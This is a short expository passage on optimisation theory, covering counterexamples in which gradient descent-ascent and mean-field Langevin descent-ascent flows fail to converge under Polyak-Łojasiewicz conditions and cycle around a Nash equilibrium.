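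Mourrat (2026), in *PL Conditions Do Not Guarantee Convergence of Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*, constructs a smooth function f(x, y) that meets the two-sided PL condition on a square and has a single critical point, a Nash equilibrium. Near this point, f is ½γx² + xy − ½γy² with γ ≈ 0.25, and the descent-ascent flow converges. Further out, a region of starting points leads to closed loops around the equilibrium. The same can happen when f is strongly convex in x and meets only the PL condition in y.

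On an interval, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition is equivalent to positive curvature wherever the slope is zero, and it does not restrict the sign of the curvature elsewhere. Green's theorem shows that this freedom permits the loops, since f_xx − f_yy must average to zero over the area that a closed loop of the flow encloses. The difference is positive near Mourrat's equilibrium, so it must be negative somewhere else inside the loop, and there at least one player's own curvature has the wrong sign. Strong convexity in x and strong concavity in y together would rule that out.

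Mourrat also proves that under the two-sided condition, apart from trivial cases, the flow converges from starts close enough to the equilibrium. Other researchers have proved convergence from every start for modified versions in which one player moves much faster than the other. The counterexample covers only the flow. Mourrat expects discrete steps can fail in the same way but has not proved it.

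Randomising the players' choices does not guarantee convergence either. In mean-field Langevin descent-ascent, each player adjusts a probability distribution over positions instead of a single position, and the objective includes a reward for spreading the distribution out. Researchers had proved that the method converges when it starts near the solution, and had asked, as an open problem, whether it converges from every start. *Oscillating Solutions to the Mean-Field Langevin Descent-Ascent Flow* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the payoff has two wells in each coordinate and the ordinary descent-ascent flow already has a cycle.
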